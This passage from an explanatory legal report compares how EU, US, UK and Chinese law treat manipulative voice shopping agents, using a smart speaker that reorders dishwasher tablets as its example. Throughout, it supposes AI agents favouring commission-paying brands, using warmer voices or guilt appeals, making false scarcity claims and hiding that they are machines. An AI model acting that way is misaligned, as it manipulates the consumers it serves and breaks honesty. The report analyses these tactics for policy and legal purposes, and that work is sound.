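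### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and close several of these gaps. The proposal is not yet binding because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, gives 2030 as the latest date for full application.

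Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an interface. Unlike the AI Act, it would not require significant harm. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal lists 62 practices that would always be unfair, ten of them deceptive patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The question "Are you sure you want to save £3 on them?" comes close to the latter.

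The Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law. This would let it ban a trick specific to speech, such as lowering the volume for cancellation instructions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and would extend it to the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones.

Article 26 deals with software that makes contracts for consumers. On first use, people would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only purchases that meet criteria they set, or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, highlights an exception. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even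 if the user has chosen not to confirm any purchases.

This clause would change the maker's incentives when a cook says, "Keep us in dishwasher tablets." Both brands pay the maker a commission, so the agent would have to ask the cook every month, whichever brand it picked. A rival agent funded by subscriptions could reorder without asking. The maker would have to choose between its commission and the convenience it is selling. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative designs follow predictably from business incentives, and this clause is unusual because it acts on those incentives directly. It doesn't cover financial services, where a bad recommendation can cost far more than £3.

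However, asking users to confirm a purchase protects them only as far as the accompanying notice informs them. In the typed book experiment, most people chose sponsored titles despite a warning and labels. A cook who hears "We earn commission on this. Shall I order it?" may say yes every month without learning that brand B costs £9. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to a digital rights group, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users.

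Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, views the proposal more favourably. He says it covers matters that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act leave unregulated, including buying agents. Dolejš notes that the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's research into AI agents. Busch is therefore well informed about those articles but not a detached judge of them.

The Commission also wants to enforce the rules itself in large cross-border cases. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the proposal includes fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover and a right to reach a human in customer service.

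### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- They can't reasonably avoid the injury.
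- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the £30,000 spread over 10,000 cooks is more likely to count here than under the AI Act. The second condition is more difficult to meet, because a cook who hears "£12" and "£9" could avoid the loss by choosing brand B, whatever the voices sound like. If the speaker never mentions brand B, the loss is harder to avoid, though the maker would reply that the cook could have checked the app.

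In 2013, FTC staff wrote to search engine companies about paid results. They advised services that read results aloud to disclose advertising at a volume and pace that ordinary listeners can follow. The letters are guidance rather than law, but they make it difficult for a company to argue that spoken results can't include a disclosure.

The FTC's best-known cases about purchases concern consent. In 2016, a federal court held Amazon liable for billing parents for children's unauthorized in-app purchases. The same reasoning could apply to a speaker that takes a child's "yes" as an order. In September 2025, Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

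The Prime case relied partly on a 2010 law that requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. The FTC had also written a detailed "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. Since that month, California has gone further by requiring businesses to let its residents cancel a renewing subscription through the same medium they used to sign up. That requirement would make it hard to defend the Echo that Owens and colleagues tested in 2022, which could start a Prime membership by voice but not end one.

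The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts sales calls that use artificial or prerecorded voices. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial, so a company generally needs consent before its AI agent calls someone. For telemarketing, the commission's rules require that consent in writing. Each unlawful call can cost the company $500, or $1,500 if the violation was wilful. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the Act, which makes its rules less secure. The Act does not protect someone who phones a shop and reaches an AI agent.

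State laws on disclosing that a speaker is a machine vary:

- California has since 2019 banned using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something. The law covers websites and apps, so ordinary phone calls seem to fall outside it.
- Utah requires a business's AI to admit what it is when a consumer clearly asks.
- Maine requires a notice when a chatbot used in trade could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, and its definition includes spoken conversation.

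New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Both require safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires these reminders for users the company knows are minors. The California law exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor produce replies likely to stir emotion. A speaker that only takes orders is therefore exempt, but one that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it later may not be.

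### The United Kingdom and China

The cook pays in pounds, so the order most likely falls under UK law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 carries over most of the EU's rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the UK version has applied since 6 April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority previously had to go to court, but under the Act it can decide itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. As in the EU, buyers have 14 days to cancel most distance purchases.

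The UK has no equivalent of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, so an agent has no general duty to say that it is a machine. Letting customers think it is human could still be misleading if that affected what they bought, as it apparently did in the sales calls that Luo and colleagues studied. Automated marketing calls need the recipient's prior consent.

China regulates human-like services more directly. Its measures on anthropomorphic AI took effect in July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, by text or voice. The December 2025 draft included a ban on using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. "Unreasonable" is a lower threshold than "significant harm" and leaves more to the regulator's discretion. A speaker that only sells tablets would hardly count as engaging people emotionally.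 Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require an audible cue in some synthetic audio, which a listener can use even with wet hands.

### Kuss and Leenes on emotionally skilled agents

In 2020, Kuss and Leenes argued that European law protected people's data reasonably well but did not address what was new about agents that sound human and respond to emotion. In their analysis, a person who answers a call from such an agent has no contract with its provider, so the provider needs either consent or a legitimate interest to process what that person says. A legitimate interest can't justify manipulative processing, and inferences about someone's mental health would require explicit consent or another special ground. Kuss and Leenes also read the data protection principle of fairness as requiring the agent to reveal that it is synthetic.

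But that reading depended on a general word. The ePrivacy Directive's specific rules on automated calls apply only to direct marketing, so a restaurant that Duplex called to book a table had no clear right to know whether the caller was a machine. A planned ePrivacy Regulation would have defined automated calls more broadly but included no general duty of disclosure, and the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

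Article 50 has closed the clearest of these gaps because it protects anyone who talks to the system, including a receptionist who never chose to. The notice about emotion recognition partly closes another. But a notice does little to stop people from confiding in a machine that sounds human, which also worried Kuss and Leenes. The AI Act's ban applies only when significant harm is likely.

They also foresaw private individuals using such agents on each other. The AI Act's duties on users exempt personal, non-professional activity, and consumer law binds only traders, so neither does much to restrict someone who has an agent charm a friend into lending money. Fraud law still applies, and the agent's provider must still design it to disclose that it is an AI.

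The gap in the law was always narrower for shops than Kuss and Leenes's argument suggests. They set consumer law aside because applying it would have required details of particular uses. But in 2020 the directive on unfair practices already banned misleading presentation by any trader, whatever voice the trader used.

### Lawful, though arguably manipulative

The table gives the most likely legal answer for each tactic. Except where noted, the answers assume that the speaker discloses its commission.

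| Tactic | EU and UK now | United States now | EU under the proposed Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that two boxes are left | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Commission decides the ranking, undisclosed | Very probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Naming only brand A | Usually lawful | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| One appeal to guilt | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Doubtful |
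| Warm voice for brand A, flat for brand B | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Doubtful |
| Choosing the best-selling voice for everything | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |

Naming only brand A is usually lawful because consumer law requires a seller to describe the product it offers, not to mention a cheaper one. Disclosing the commission satisfies the rule on paid rankings. Only a duty to act in the user's interests would prohibit leaving out the cheaper product, and the proposed Act does not impose that duty, since it requires only disclosure and confirmation.

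The two voices are lawful mainly because the effect is small and hard to prove. EU regulators and courts can require a trader to provide evidence for its factual claims, but a warm tone isn't a factual claim. The best evidence would be the maker's own tests. A case under the existing rules on misleading presentation would be much stronger if those tests showed that the flat voice for brand B had cost thousands of cooks £3 each, and the maker had kept it for that reason.
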